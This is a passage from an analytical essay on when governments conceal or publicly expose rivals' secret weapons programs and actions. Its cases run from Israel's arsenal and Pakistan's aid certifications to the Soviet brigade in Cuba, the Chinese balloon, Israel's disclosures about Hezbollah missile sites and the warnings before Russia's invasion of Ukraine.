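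Kissinger's stated reasons concerned how other countries would react. That summer he described public knowledge of the arsenal as "almost as dangerous as possession itself". Arab governments might ask for Soviet nuclear protection, which Moscow would find harder to refuse once everyone accepted that Israel had the bomb. A State Department paper predicted that countries able to build weapons would be more likely to do so, and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the five concealments, this one has some of the best evidence that officials feared imitation, because they made that argument to each other in private while deciding.

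They were also protecting a friendly government. Kissinger wrote that the United States could not control the program and "may not want to try". An official who is unsure whether to stop a program has a reason to hide it, whatever neighbouring states might do. Protecting sources barely comes up in the documents that Carnegie and Carson cite.

Pressure from the American public did matter, but in the opposite direction from the one Nitze described. Washington's best leverage was to withhold the Phantom jets that Israel had ordered. In a July 1969 memo, Kissinger warned Nixon that doing so would bring enormous political pressure at home. The administration could defend itself only by giving its reason, which would reveal Israel's arsenal. Staying silent about the weapons therefore meant giving up the threat most likely to influence Israel. A government that keeps a rival's secret may face the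 same problem, since sanctions are hard to impose without a stated reason.

*The New York Times* reported on Israel's arsenal in 1970. Officials had expected the news to come out gradually and hoped that enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back for at least five to ten years. Neither Washington nor Israel confirmed the report, so no government had to respond to an established fact.

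### Pakistan and the aid laws

American officials had a more concrete reason to avoid a public finding about Pakistan. Under the 1985 Pressler Amendment, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In 1986 the United States concluded that Pakistan could produce a weapon. Ronald Reagan kept certifying that it had none, partly by distinguishing between being able to assemble a device and possessing one.

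The law constrained the president more tightly than voters usually can. A leader who exposes a program can try to persuade the public not to demand a response, or offer a milder one. A president who made the official finding about Pakistan would have had to cut off the aid, whether or not any voter cared. Newspaper reports about the program did not trigger the cutoff, because the law applied only to what the president certified. Of all the cases here, this one gives the clearest reason to think that official acknowledgement can bind a government when a leak does not. But the finding did not have to be public to bind Reagan, since sending it to Congress in secret would have had the same effect.

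The aid mattered because Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Carnegie and Carson accept that their explanation does not account for the whole case, but they point out that Washington had decided on concealment before the Soviet invasion of December 1979. They also say that Washington did not try to hide the program before 1980, and was instead imposing sanctions and giving France intelligence to stop the sale of a nuclear plant. So even if the plan was older, Washington began to carry it out around the time of the invasion. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify and the aid stopped. Pakistan's program had not suddenly become easier to copy or detect, so the timing suggests that the value of the alliance had decided the matter.

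Officials also feared imitation. They expected India to respond by building its own nuclear force, and a 1982 assessment raised the possibility that India or Israel would attack Pakistan's facilities first. Exposing the program could therefore lead to a strike by a third country, even if the public in the disclosing country demanded no action.

American officials also thought that publicity would make Pakistan harder to persuade. A 1979 State Department paper warned that "premature publicity could scuttle the effort" to restrain the program. A later analysis noted how sensitive Pakistani leaders were to the charge that their country was a superpower's pawn. These officials expected, as Kurizaki's model predicts, that a government will resist a demand made in public that it might have met in private. But quiet pressure did not stop Pakistan either, so their fears do not prove that publicity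 prevented a deal.

### The Syrian reactor

In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials showed White House officials photographs taken inside a building in the eastern Syrian desert. The building held a nearly finished nuclear reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium for its weapons. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it.

In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush describes one option as exposing the reactor jointly with allies and demanding that Syria dismantle it under international inspection. He reasoned that if Syria refused, the United States would have a clear public rationale for using force. In the theory of audience costs, this stronger case for force is a danger, but Bush saw it as an advantage, presumably because he expected to be able to choose whether to attack.

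He preferred demanding inspections to bombing because the evidence was uncertain. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium. After the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, he did not think he could justify an attack on that evidence.

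Olmert found the plan disturbing. Publicity would have warned Syria, which could have moved in air defences or civilians while diplomats argued. The delay was also dangerous because bombing a reactor after it had started running could spread radioactive material. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007 without announcing it. Bush suggested waiting a while and then revealing the operation to isolate Syria. Olmert wanted total secrecy so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not be forced to retaliate.

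Protecting sources may have contributed to the silence before Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, given where the photographs came from. It explains less of the silence afterwards, when Syria knew that someone had found the reactor. Washington was also shielding an ally, since Bush kept quiet at Olmert's request. Imitation was a lesser concern because the bombing was unlikely to encourage other states to build a reactor. Olmert was concerned that publicity would put pressure on Assad to retaliate, not that it would put pressure on Israel to act, since Israel had already done so. This makes the case the best support for the claim that publicity can trap the rival.

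Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace, denied having a reactor, cleared away the ruins and did not strike back. Olmert had predicted this, although Syria was much the weaker side and might have held back anyway. American newspapers reported within weeks that the target had been a reactor. As with the Israeli arsenal in 1970, the lack of official confirmation seems to have mattered more than secrecy, because Assad could keep denying a newspaper story.

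The United States published its evidence in April 2008, seven months after the raid. Bush said that disclosing it sooner might have raised the risk of confrontation or retaliation. Like General Anderson's remarks in Seoul in 1953, the disclosure came when the public had nothing left to demand.

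## Case histories in which publicity pushed the exposing government to act

In 1979, 2002 and 2023, American officials found a rival doing something it had not admitted to. Each time they began to deal with it in private, but the news got out before they had finished. A senator in 1979, reporters in 2002 and a newspaper photographer in 2023 largely determined when the public found out, and the government made its own announcement within a day or so. The cases are therefore better evidence of what a government does once the public knows than of what happens when a leader chooses to disclose a discovery.

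### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Two-thirds of the Senate had to approve it. According to Time's September 1979 report *The Storm over Cuba*, Senate opinion was shifting in favor of the treaty when Congress left for its August break.

Intelligence analysts were meanwhile re-examining the Soviet soldiers in Cuba. According to *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, analysts had picked up vague references to a "brigade" since 1975, but only in July 1979 did they conclude that it was separate from the advisers who trained Cuban troops. They did not know when it had arrived, though it could have been as early as 1962, and they had no direct evidence of its purpose.

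The first leak came at once. According to an editor's note in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordinating Committee Meeting*, an aide to Jesse Helms, a senator who opposed the treaty, passed the story to ABC News. ABC broadcast it on 20 July, along with the administration's denials. Frank Church's Senate committee issued a statement, which Turner had helped to draft, arguing that the Soviet forces were not significant. Only Richard Stone of Florida dissented. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance assured him in writing that there was no evidence of a substantial build-up, and not much happened for a month.

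On 17 August a satellite observed the brigade exercising on its own, and analysts decided that it was a combat unit of 2,000 to 3,000 men. Vance received their report on 28 August and asked the Soviet embassy for an explanation. According to *Time*, officials hoped to keep the matter quiet until the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, returned from Moscow. But the finding had appeared in a CIA summary with a fairly wide readership, so they decided to brief key senators. An official telephoned Church, who was at home in Idaho preparing for a hard re-election campaign. Church said he didn't think he could keep the news to himself, and the official replied that nobody had expected him to. Church then called Vance, who warned him only against exaggerating. On the evening of 30 August, according to *Standoff in Cuba*, Church told reporters in Boise about the brigade and demanded its immediate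 withdrawal.

Church's announcement falls between a leak and an official exposure. The State Department's statement the next day was clearly an official exposure. Officials confirmed that the unit existed, said that it posed no threat to the United States and made no promises. They had denied a similar story in July.

The government stuck to the facts for five days. On 5 September Vance told reporters that the brigade was a very serious matter and that he would not be satisfied with the status quo (State Department, *Press Conference*, 1979). Two days later Carter said that "this status quo is not acceptable". Both men added that the brigade could not attack the United States. Carter seems to have believed this. He told congressional leaders that week that the brigade posed no threat and that the news might usefully embarrass Fidel Castro. He had drawn a red line over something he apparently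 did not think dangerous, and meeting his demand would require the Soviet Union to undo an arrangement that might be 17 years old.

Pressure from the Senate explains much of this. Church had demanded a withdrawal before Carter or Vance promised anything, and he soon said that the treaty had no chance while the troops stayed. Henry Jackson, who opposed the treaty anyway, called it dead unless they left. This inaction cost was unusually concentrated. Carter could have waited for the general public to lose interest, but 34 senators could block the treaty.

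The red line then put further pressure on the administration to act. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a National Security Council Meeting* records what Carter's advisers said on 17 September. Vance, Vice President Walter Mondale and Lloyd Cutler, who was managing the treaty's passage, wanted to ask the Soviets for a cooperative gesture. Because the administration had called the brigade unacceptable, they argued, the United States would have to change the situation by itself if Moscow refused. It could watch Cuba more closely and reinforce its naval base at Guantanamo, then tell the Senate that it had corrected the problem. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the public would dismiss those steps as cosmetic. They also wanted a larger defence budget and more forces in the Indian Ocean.

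Carter told the meeting that Americans were demanding action and would give the administration no more than "a couple of weeks". He asked for a review of twelve possible measures, none of which was removing the brigade by force. They included further sales to China, draft registration and a delay in the Senate vote on SALT II, the treaty he had signed.

Gartzke and Lupu doubted that documents would show leaders worrying about audience costs, but this one does. Vance's side felt bound by the word "unacceptable," which is an example of an inconsistency cost. Carter worried more about voters who wanted action, many of whom would have wanted it whatever he had said.

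The Soviets understood the Americans' difficulty but would not make concessions to resolve it. Dobrynin delivered a note that same day ruling out any withdrawal. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Vance then suggested, off the record, that Moscow could abolish the brigade's headquarters and move some of its tanks and artillery without backing down. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, rejected this in New York a week or so later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting, he said he understood that the administration's statements had put Vance in a delicate position, but that the Americans had to find the way out. He suggested that they publish the Soviet statement that the unit was a training center and announce that they had taken note of it.

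It is hard to tell whether publicity made the Soviets more stubborn. In *Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff*, Brement thought the first Soviet reply was mild enough that Moscow might be looking for a way out. But the Soviet press had ignored Vance's statement, so the Soviet public put little pressure on the leaders. The leaders also seem to have thought they were in the right. In the University of Maryland's *Minutes of CPSU CC Politburo Meeting, 27 September 1979* (1979), Brezhnev tells his own colleagues that the Americans invented the brigade. A government that believed the other side had accepted its troops for 17 years might well have refused a private request too.

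Carter gave way on 1 October. In a televised address (State Department 1979), he said the United States had persuasive evidence of a combat brigade but had assurances from the highest levels in Moscow that the unit did only training and would continue to do only that. He announced closer surveillance, a new military headquarters in Florida and more exercises in the Caribbean. The brigade stayed in Cuba. This was roughly the solution Gromyko had offered, with some military measures added, and Carter could have taken much the same position on 5 September without having to back down.

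The delay probably did the most damage. Before the brigade became news, the Senate had expected to debate the treaty in October and November and then vote. By early September, its majority leader was talking about December or later. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown*, Brown and McIntyre told Carter that the affair had encouraged the treaty's critics to think they could defeat it, and urged him to commit publicly to higher defence spending. Church's committee approved the treaty 9 to 6 in November, but the full Senate had not voted when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. Carter then asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

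Turner later wrote, in *The Stupidity of "Intelligence"*, that the reporting on the brigade had directly helped to scuttle SALT II. According to a History News Network article, quiet diplomacy would very likely have settled the matter if the intelligence had not leaked half-analysed. That seems too confident given how firmly Moscow refused. On the original timetable, the Senate would have voted before the invasion of Afghanistan. The dispute over the brigade therefore deprived the treaty of its best chance of approval, though the treaty might still have fallen short of the 67 votes it needed.

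The red line also remained after the crisis ended. In October Church proposed that the Senate approve the treaty only if the president affirmed that Soviet forces in Cuba had no combat role. When the brigade, which Washington had overlooked for years, held another exercise in February 1980, Carter's advisers met to decide what to tell the public. The CIA's representative said that such exercises took place about twice a year. Brown said that this one was not fundamentally different from earlier ones, and Brzezinski replied, "we expected them not to do it". Cutler reminded everyone that Church's condition complicated the president's decision, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Vance gave them 24 hours to come up with something to say about the routine exercise.

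Many people blamed the handling of the affair more than the publicity. Gloria Duffy called her study of it *Crisis Mangling and the Cuban Brigade* (1983), and a newspaper report from the time, *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, found the same opinion among Carter's friends and enemies. In *Cool Hand Nuke* (2012), Crall and Martin compare the affair with the submarine base that the Soviet Union began building at Cienfuegos, Cuba, in 1970, which they consider potentially more serious than the missiles of 1962. Richard Nixon's government never presented the base as a crisis, and the Soviets gave it up. Crall and Martin slightly overstate the secrecy when they say the dispute stayed out of the public eye, since the Pentagon confirmed the construction to reporters that September. If anything, this strengthens their point about presentation, because Nixon avoided a public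 confrontation even after the news was out. But an unfinished base is easier to give up than a brigade already in its barracks, and Nixon had no treaty waiting in the Senate.

### North Korea's uranium program

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the plutonium plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors from KEDO, a US-led international consortium. George W. Bush's government disliked the arrangement but had kept it going. According to Kerr's *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery*, the administration received an intelligence estimate in June 2002 about uranium enrichment, a second, hidden route to a bomb.

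For nearly four months officials said nothing in public, and the oil kept flowing. James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, flew to Pyongyang at the start of October. In an interview a month later, PBS's *Nuclear Weapons*, he said he had gone "to speak quietly to the North Koreans" about the program. By the account that the State Department's spokesman gave afterwards, the North Koreans admitted to it, blamed the United States and said they considered the Agreed Framework nullified. (North Korea later denied the admission.)

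The department announced all this on the evening of 16 October, about twelve days after the admission. Boucher (2002), in *North Korean Nuclear Program*, gave no reason for the timing, but by most later accounts reporters had the story and were about to publish it, which forced the department to act. Congress had voted to authorise war with Iraq on 10 and 11 October, after Kelly's meeting but before the announcement. Critics suspected the administration of withholding the news until the vote was over, so even twelve days of silence did it slight political damage.

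Little changed at first. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reported that a shipment of fuel oil reached North Korea on 18 October. South Korea and Japan went ahead with talks they had already planned, and Seoul took the admission as a sign that the North wanted to resolve the problem through dialogue. But in mid-November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil from December and review its other work in North Korea. A few days later, according to the State Department's *Transcript* (2002), Kelly was still telling reporters that Washington had made no final decision about how to respond.

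By then Washington had lost its main alternative. In December North Korea announced it would restart the Yongbyon reactor and expelled the international inspectors. In January it said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agreed Framework had never covered uranium very well, but it had kept North Korea from extracting more plutonium. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes a CIA estimate from that January that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons. The spent fuel stored at Yongbyon held enough for several more. Nobody outside North Korea knew how far the uranium program had got, but in responding to it Washington gave up its hold on the plutonium program, which was much better understood.

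It is unclear how much of this was due to publicity. The government knew about the uranium from June to October and kept sending oil, then stopped a month after the exposure. That timing suggests exposure had an effect, but in the same few weeks the North Koreans admitted to the program and said the agreement was nullified, which would have damaged the arrangement even if kept private. Some officials had also wanted to end the arrangement from the start. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that he had welcomed the intelligence as a means of breaking the Agreed Framework.

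Kelly's uncertainty in November suggests Bolton had not yet won the argument by October. If he had, my reading of Washington's position would be wrong.

Once the program was public, the administration could no longer send oil while negotiating about uranium, because it would have had to ask Congress to buy fuel for a government that everyone knew was cheating. The exposure pushed Washington toward withdrawing its side of the bargain, but it did not lead to military action.

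### The Chinese balloon

In early 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing, the first such trip in five years. The timeline below comes mainly from Deccan Herald's *China's spy balloon drifted for 7 days across US* and Cyprus Mail's *How China's balloon over America steered its way into spying history* (2023).

| Date | What the public learned | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
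| Saturday 28 January | Nothing | The military tracked a balloon entering Alaskan airspace |
| Tuesday 31 January | Nothing | The Pentagon told President Joe Biden that the balloon was over Idaho, and he began discussing military options |
| Wednesday 1 February | People in Billings, Montana, photographed a bright object in the sky | Blinken and his deputy protested privately to Chinese embassy officials |
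| Thursday 2 February | The Pentagon announced the balloon | Blinken decided to postpone his trip |
| Friday 3 February | China said the balloon was a stray weather airship and expressed regret | Blinken announced the postponement |
| Saturday 4 February | Television carried the shoot-down | A fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina |

Officials had kept quiet for nearly a week because they feared the news would derail the visit, according to a Bloomberg report that The Washington Times (2023) summarised. Like Truman's officials, who kept quiet about the Soviet pilots over Korea, they worried about the reaction at home. They were right to worry, because the trip was still planned after four days of secret tracking but was postponed about a day after the photographs appeared.

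Officials said that going to Beijing then would send the wrong signal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Blinken postpones China trip as suspected spy balloon detected over U.S* (2023). Blinken said the balloon had undermined the purpose of the visit. But the balloon was already over the country on Tuesday, when the trip was still on. The main change by Thursday was that voters could see it. Biden had made no threat or promise about balloons, so this is the clearest example of an inaction cost in the three cases.

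Publicity's effect on the decision to shoot down the balloon is less certain. Biden was discussing military options before people in Billings saw it, and he said afterwards that he had given the order on Wednesday, to be carried out as soon as it was safe. The Pentagon had advised against firing over land because of the falling debris. By Biden's account, the United States would have shot the balloon down even without the publicity. But a government can't secretly shoot down a balloon the size of a tall building, so if officials meant to save the trip by keeping the balloon secret, they would have had to let it go.

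China's statement of regret gave Washington a chance to ease tensions. Blinken noted the regret but still postponed the trip. By then, a leader who accepted China's claim that the balloon was a weather airship would have looked gullible, although a private apology on Wednesday might have saved the visit.

The U.S. Institute of Peace (2023) wrote that the episode lost the two governments an opportunity to resume cooperation and increased mistrust between them. Blinken went to Beijing in June, after a delay of between four and five months. Public attention also changed what the military looked for and how readily it fired. In the week after the shoot-down, American fighters destroyed three more objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Biden later said they had most likely belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

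### Iraq and the order of events

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations to the United Nations Security Council and showed it satellite photographs of what he said were Iraq's hidden weapons programs. Six weeks later the United States invaded. From those dates alone, this could look like the strongest example of a government binding itself by exposing a rival.

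The Bush administration was already committed to war before Powell's presentation. Congress had authorised the war four months earlier, and a large invasion force was gathering in the Gulf. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had returned from Washington and told Tony Blair that officials there now regarded military action as inevitable. The administration published its intelligence to win support for the war, and much of that intelligence turned out to be wrong.

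Checking what a government was doing just before the news came out helps avoid crediting publicity for something the government already wanted to do. In August 1979 Carter was trying to get a treaty through the Senate, and in January 2023 Blinken was preparing to fly to Beijing. Neither wanted a confrontation, so publicity is a plausible cause of what they did next. The North Korean case is more doubtful, because officials like Bolton were already looking for a way out of the agreement. Washington had ruled out sending its own troops to fight in Ukraine before it made its disclosures ahead of Russia's 2022 invasion, so the fact that it didn't send them is weak evidence that publicity doesn't push governments to act.

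## Case histories in which exposure left the government room to hold back

In the 2010s the Israeli government began publishing secret intelligence about its enemies, sometimes daily and often without saying what it would do next. Riemer and Sobelman, both veterans of Israeli military intelligence, developed the idea of coercive disclosure from this practice. If they are right that exposure can work without an explicit threat, a government can gain some leverage without committing itself to a response.

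The rival has to move the exposed site and hunt for the leak. It also has to treat its other sites as compromised, because it doesn't know what else the discloser has found. The discloser can release its intelligence in stages, adding to the disruption until the rival gives way. Riemer and Sobelman think the method works better alongside credible threats and military force.

In July 2010, Israeli officers showed reporters an aerial photograph of a Lebanese village, marked with the weapons stores and underground bunkers of Hezbollah, the armed movement that Iran supports in Lebanon. The next year, *The Washington Post* published a map from Israeli officials showing about 950 Hezbollah sites. Israel disclosed the sites to prevent a war, and it did not go on to attack them.

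### Hezbollah's missile workshops

By 2017 Iran was helping Hezbollah convert inaccurate rockets into guided missiles that could hit important Israeli infrastructure. Israel had been bombing weapons shipments in Syria since 2013 but was wary of doing so in Lebanon. As Riemer recounts in *Not by the Media Alone* (2018), Israel hit one shipment just inside Lebanon in February 2014. Hezbollah retaliated against Israeli troops, and Israel stopped attacking Lebanese territory. Hezbollah had shown it would retaliate for strikes in Lebanon, so Israel's options were already narrow before it exposed any missile workshops.

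A Kuwaiti newspaper first reported on Hezbollah's missile workshops in March 2017, and the Israeli press hinted that Israel was the source. Three months later the head of Israeli military intelligence confirmed the report in a public lecture. Israeli leaders called the matter grave but avoided threatening to attack. Over the next year they came closer to drawing a red line. By October 2018 Israel still had not issued an ultimatum, although it had repeatedly made clear, as Ghaddar and Levitt noted in *Hezbollah's Urban Missile Factories Put Civilians at Risk* (2018), that it could not allow Hezbollah to produce such missiles.

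On 27 September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of three sites near Beirut's airport. The Israeli army released a video about them, and people in Beirut received text messages. An Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah emptied the sites within days. Lebanon's foreign minister, an ally of Hezbollah, took foreign ambassadors on a tour of the sites.

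A tour of an empty building can't show whether Hezbollah had moved out or had never been there. A year later, the defence publisher Janes noted that nobody had verified Netanyahu's claim. The workshops may also have been of little use yet. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu outs Hezbollah's precision missile projects sites on U.N. stage* (2018) cited sources who said that no factory in Lebanon could convert missiles on an industrial scale. The exposure probably delayed Hezbollah somewhat, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Israeli officials.

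Netanyahu later said that the sites had closed and that Hezbollah was trying to open others, according to The New Arab's *Netanyahu claims Hizballah using new sites to make precision-guided missiles*. The Algemeiner's *Israeli PM Netanyahu Says Hezbollah Shuttered Precision-Guided Missile Plants After Exposure* reports that he put Hezbollah's stock at no more than "a few dozen" precision missiles. The closures gave him a result to show voters without the use of force, and that result would have lowered any audience cost of inaction.

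Hezbollah continued its missile project elsewhere. On 25 August 2019 two drones, almost certainly Israeli, came down in a southern suburb of Beirut. Naharnet's *Dahiyeh Drone Attack Targeted Iranian Guided-Missile Technology* cited a report in *The Times* of London that the drones had targeted crates thought to hold machinery for mixing missile propellant. Israel then published more about the missile project. Israel Hayom's *The ball is now in Nasrallah's court* (2019) interpreted that week's disclosures as a red line that Israel would defend even if that meant war.

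Israel's later conduct doesn't fit the view that two years of exposures had finally bound it to act. Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles across the border on 1 September, Israel replied with artillery, and the shooting stopped. Crisis Group's *Hezbollah and Israel* (2019) called the drone attack and Hezbollah's limited reply the first major breaches of the status quo in 13 years. Al-Monitor's *Hezbollah, Israel losing red lines* (2019) reported that Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, declared that there were "no more red lines" and denied having any precision missile factories. The Israeli army had meanwhile found another plant, in the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon, and published pictures of it but did not bomb it. In September 2020 it exposed three more sites in Beirut, one of them under a building that housed more than 70 families, according to IDF's *Exposed* (2021). Again Israel did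 not attack openly, so if it had drawn a red line in 2019, it did not enforce it for years.

The full-scale war of 2024 grew out of the fighting that began when Hezbollah fired on Israel the day after Hamas's October 2023 attack. Hours before the ceasefire in November 2024, Israeli jets bombed a 1.4-kilometre underground missile plant near the Syrian border. The army called it Hezbollah's largest, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF says it hit Hezbollah's largest precision missile production site* (2024). Seven years of exposure had not stopped the program, and there is little sign that exposure had forced Israel to attack it.

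### A rival that feels safe

A month after Netanyahu's speech, Riemer warned that the exposures were harming Israel, though not by locking it into an attack. Because no credible threat of force backed them, they suggested to Iran and Hezbollah that Israel was afraid to act in Lebanon. Riemer thought that the exposures had left Israel as able to attack as before, and that it had probably never intended to attack.

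The earlier example of the hidden site shows how a discloser can keep its freedom to hold back but lose the leverage it had before it published anything. Suppose the rival loses only 1 more by conceding in public than by conceding quietly. It then gives way to a public demand only if it thinks the chance of action is above five in six, and to a private one only if it thinks the chance is above two in three. If its estimate starts at 90 percent and an exposure with no consequences lowers it to 60 percent, both the next public demand and the next private warning will fail.

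Israel probably lost less than this, because Hezbollah had seen since 2014 that Israel avoided attacking Lebanon. A government that exposed a rival's program would lose more if the rival had overestimated that government's resolve.

Holding back can also lead to escalation later. Riemer concluded that Israel would have to take greater risks to be believed, such as issuing an ultimatum or bombing the known sites. The drone attack on Beirut came ten months later. Israel may have wanted to repair its reputation, or it may simply have found valuable machinery it could hit. If reputation was the reason, the exposures contributed to the attack by making Israel look timid rather than by making voters impatient.

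Israel did sometimes follow an exposure with force. In April 2019 the army published a photograph of Bahaa Abu al-Atta, a commander of the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza, and blamed him for rocket fire. Israel killed him that November. Riemer treats the photograph as a warning of what would happen if the rockets continued. Israel could expect a much smaller war from killing one commander in Gaza than from attacking a factory in Beirut. This difference probably explains its choices better than anything it had said in public.

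A government that regularly exposes secrets takes on a milder commitment to keep doing so. Riemer points out that once a government is known for exposing secrets, a rival may interpret its silence as ignorance or restraint.

A government that exposes a rival's program can also lose control of the reaction. In the early 1960s, Israel campaigned against the German scientists who were helping Egypt build missiles. *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure* (Riemer and Podeh, 2026) uses the case to show that such campaigns can achieve too little, go beyond their aims, or harm the discloser politically and diplomatically. The campaign alarmed the Israeli public when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion wanted good relations with West Germany. Ben-Gurion tried to calm the public, and Isser Harel, the intelligence chief who had stirred up the alarm, resigned in March 1963.

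### Warnings about Russia and China

In October 2021 American intelligence officials told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Biden's government first tried a private warning, as Calabresi reported in *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (2024). CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in early November and told Vladimir Putin, by telephone, what the United States knew. Burns felt he had made no progress, and European governments thought the Americans were overreacting. The White House then gave a package of declassified evidence to *The Washington Post*, which used it in a story on 3 December. By mid-February American and British officials were exposing Russian plans almost daily.

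The government disclosed the plans partly because it feared a backlash if people found out it had hidden them. Eric Green, then the senior White House official for Russia, was unusually direct about this motive. He told Calabresi that if the government had kept the plans secret and people had later learned that it knew, "that would be an untenable situation".

The disclosures concerned Russia's plan to invade Ukraine rather than a weapons program, but they show how a government can limit its commitments. On 8 December 2021, before the regular official disclosures began, Biden told reporters that he was not considering sending American troops to defend Ukraine. He threatened severe economic sanctions instead. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the United States imposed sanctions, sent more weapons and kept its troops out. Critics who thought this was too little could not accuse Biden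 of breaking his word. The White House spokesman John Kirby said that one aim of the disclosures was to avoid drawing the United States directly into the war.

Riemer argues in INSS's *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* that the disclosures themselves signaled that the West would not fight. A government that expected to go to war would have guarded its best sources because it would have needed them on the battlefield. Giving up a source shows that a government cares about the issue, but it could also reassure a rival that the government won't fight. Biden had explicitly ruled out sending troops, so Putin did not have to infer this from the disclosures.

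*Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) raises the possibility that public warnings of the invasion left Putin unable to back down without losing face. Riemer doubts this. If Putin was threatening to invade to win concessions, the warnings made his threat more believable, and he could have dropped it in exchange for something. If he had already decided to invade, embarrassment would not have stopped him.

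Russia's denials also left Putin room to call off the invasion. His government had dismissed the warnings as hysteria, so he could have said that the Americans had imagined the plan. An American official had predicted that Putin would order the invasion on 16 February. The day passed without an invasion, and Russia falsely announced that it was withdrawing forces. Kirby says that the disclosures delayed the attack by at least a week, while Riemer thinks they may have brought it forward. Nobody can settle the question without Russian records.

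Publicity put more visible pressure on America's allies than on the United States. In December the new German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, still hoped for a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February, with the disclosures feeding debate in parliaments and the press, he was warning Russia of serious consequences. France and Germany published no intelligence of their own. They had less of it, and French analysts thought Russia was bluffing. But both governments were also trying to negotiate with Putin, and Dylan and Maguire conclude that an exposure campaign would have constrained their choices. Nilsson's claim that disclosure can make negotiation hard therefore seems to apply better to governments that wanted to mediate than to the United States, which had already decided how far it would go.

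A government that exposes a plan also risks its reputation if the plan is never carried out. In early February American officials said that Russia was preparing a film of a fake Ukrainian attack, and reporters demanded evidence. In *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (2022), Harrington asked how anyone could tell, if no film appeared, whether the intelligence was wrong or Russia had changed its plans because of the exposure. This cost comes from seeming mistaken, and a leader can incur it without having promised to do anything.

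On 19 February 2023, two weeks after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said on television that China was considering sending weapons to Russia. He warned that sending them would have serious consequences, as he had told China's top diplomat in person the day before. China denied any such plan. That July the deputy national security adviser, Jon Finer, said the United States had used disclosures to deter Russian arms deals with China and Iran.

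China could comply easily, because it only had to keep withholding weapons it denied planning to send. That is a much smaller concession than closing a working factory, and outsiders can't tell whether Beijing had ever decided to send the weapons. Blinken's phrase also committed his government to very little. When Washington later accused Chinese companies of supplying parts for Russian weapons, it imposed sanctions on them, which was enough to count as a consequence. Calabresi reports that similar disclosures did not stop North Korea from arming Russia or Iran from supporting the Houthis, the armed movement attacking ships in the Red Sea. The United States did not go to war with North Korea or Iran in those cases either.

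### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile, an issue it had raised privately with Moscow the year before. It urged Russia to return to compliance but set no deadline. Russia denied the charge and, by early 2017, had begun to deploy the missile.

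The United States stayed in the treaty for five years after the accusation. Members of Congress complained, and in 2017 Congress authorised money for research on an American missile of the same class, but the pressure was far weaker than what Carter faced over the Soviet brigade in Cuba. In October 2018 President Donald Trump said that the United States would leave. That December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations when the deadline passed and formally withdrew in August 2019.

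Trump announced his decision to leave the INF Treaty before Pompeo set the 60-day deadline, which weakens the argument that the charge bound nobody until the government added a deadline. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued for leaving the treaty years earlier, and had welcomed the intelligence on North Korea's uranium as a way out of another agreement. A government that exposes a secret program and wants to hold back can't be sure that its successor will do the same. The 2014 exposure did not force Barack Obama's government to do much, but it gave Trump's government a ready justification for leaving the treaty.

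### Accusations over hacking

Governments accuse each other of cyberattacks far more often than they expose weapons programs. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official accusations, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. The United States began making them in 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing commercial secrets, and has averaged about one a month since.

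Nobody seems to have counted how many of these hacking accusations led to sanctions, indictments or nothing, or measured whether leaders lost support when nothing followed. A count would be hard to interpret because an indictment is often the accusation itself. The government then exposes the hackers and responds to them at the same time, so voters have no time in between to ask what it will do. Some well-known American cases show the range of responses.

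| Accusation | What the United States did in public |
|---|---|
| North Korea hacked the film company Sony Pictures (December 2014) | Promised a proportional response and imposed sanctions two weeks later |
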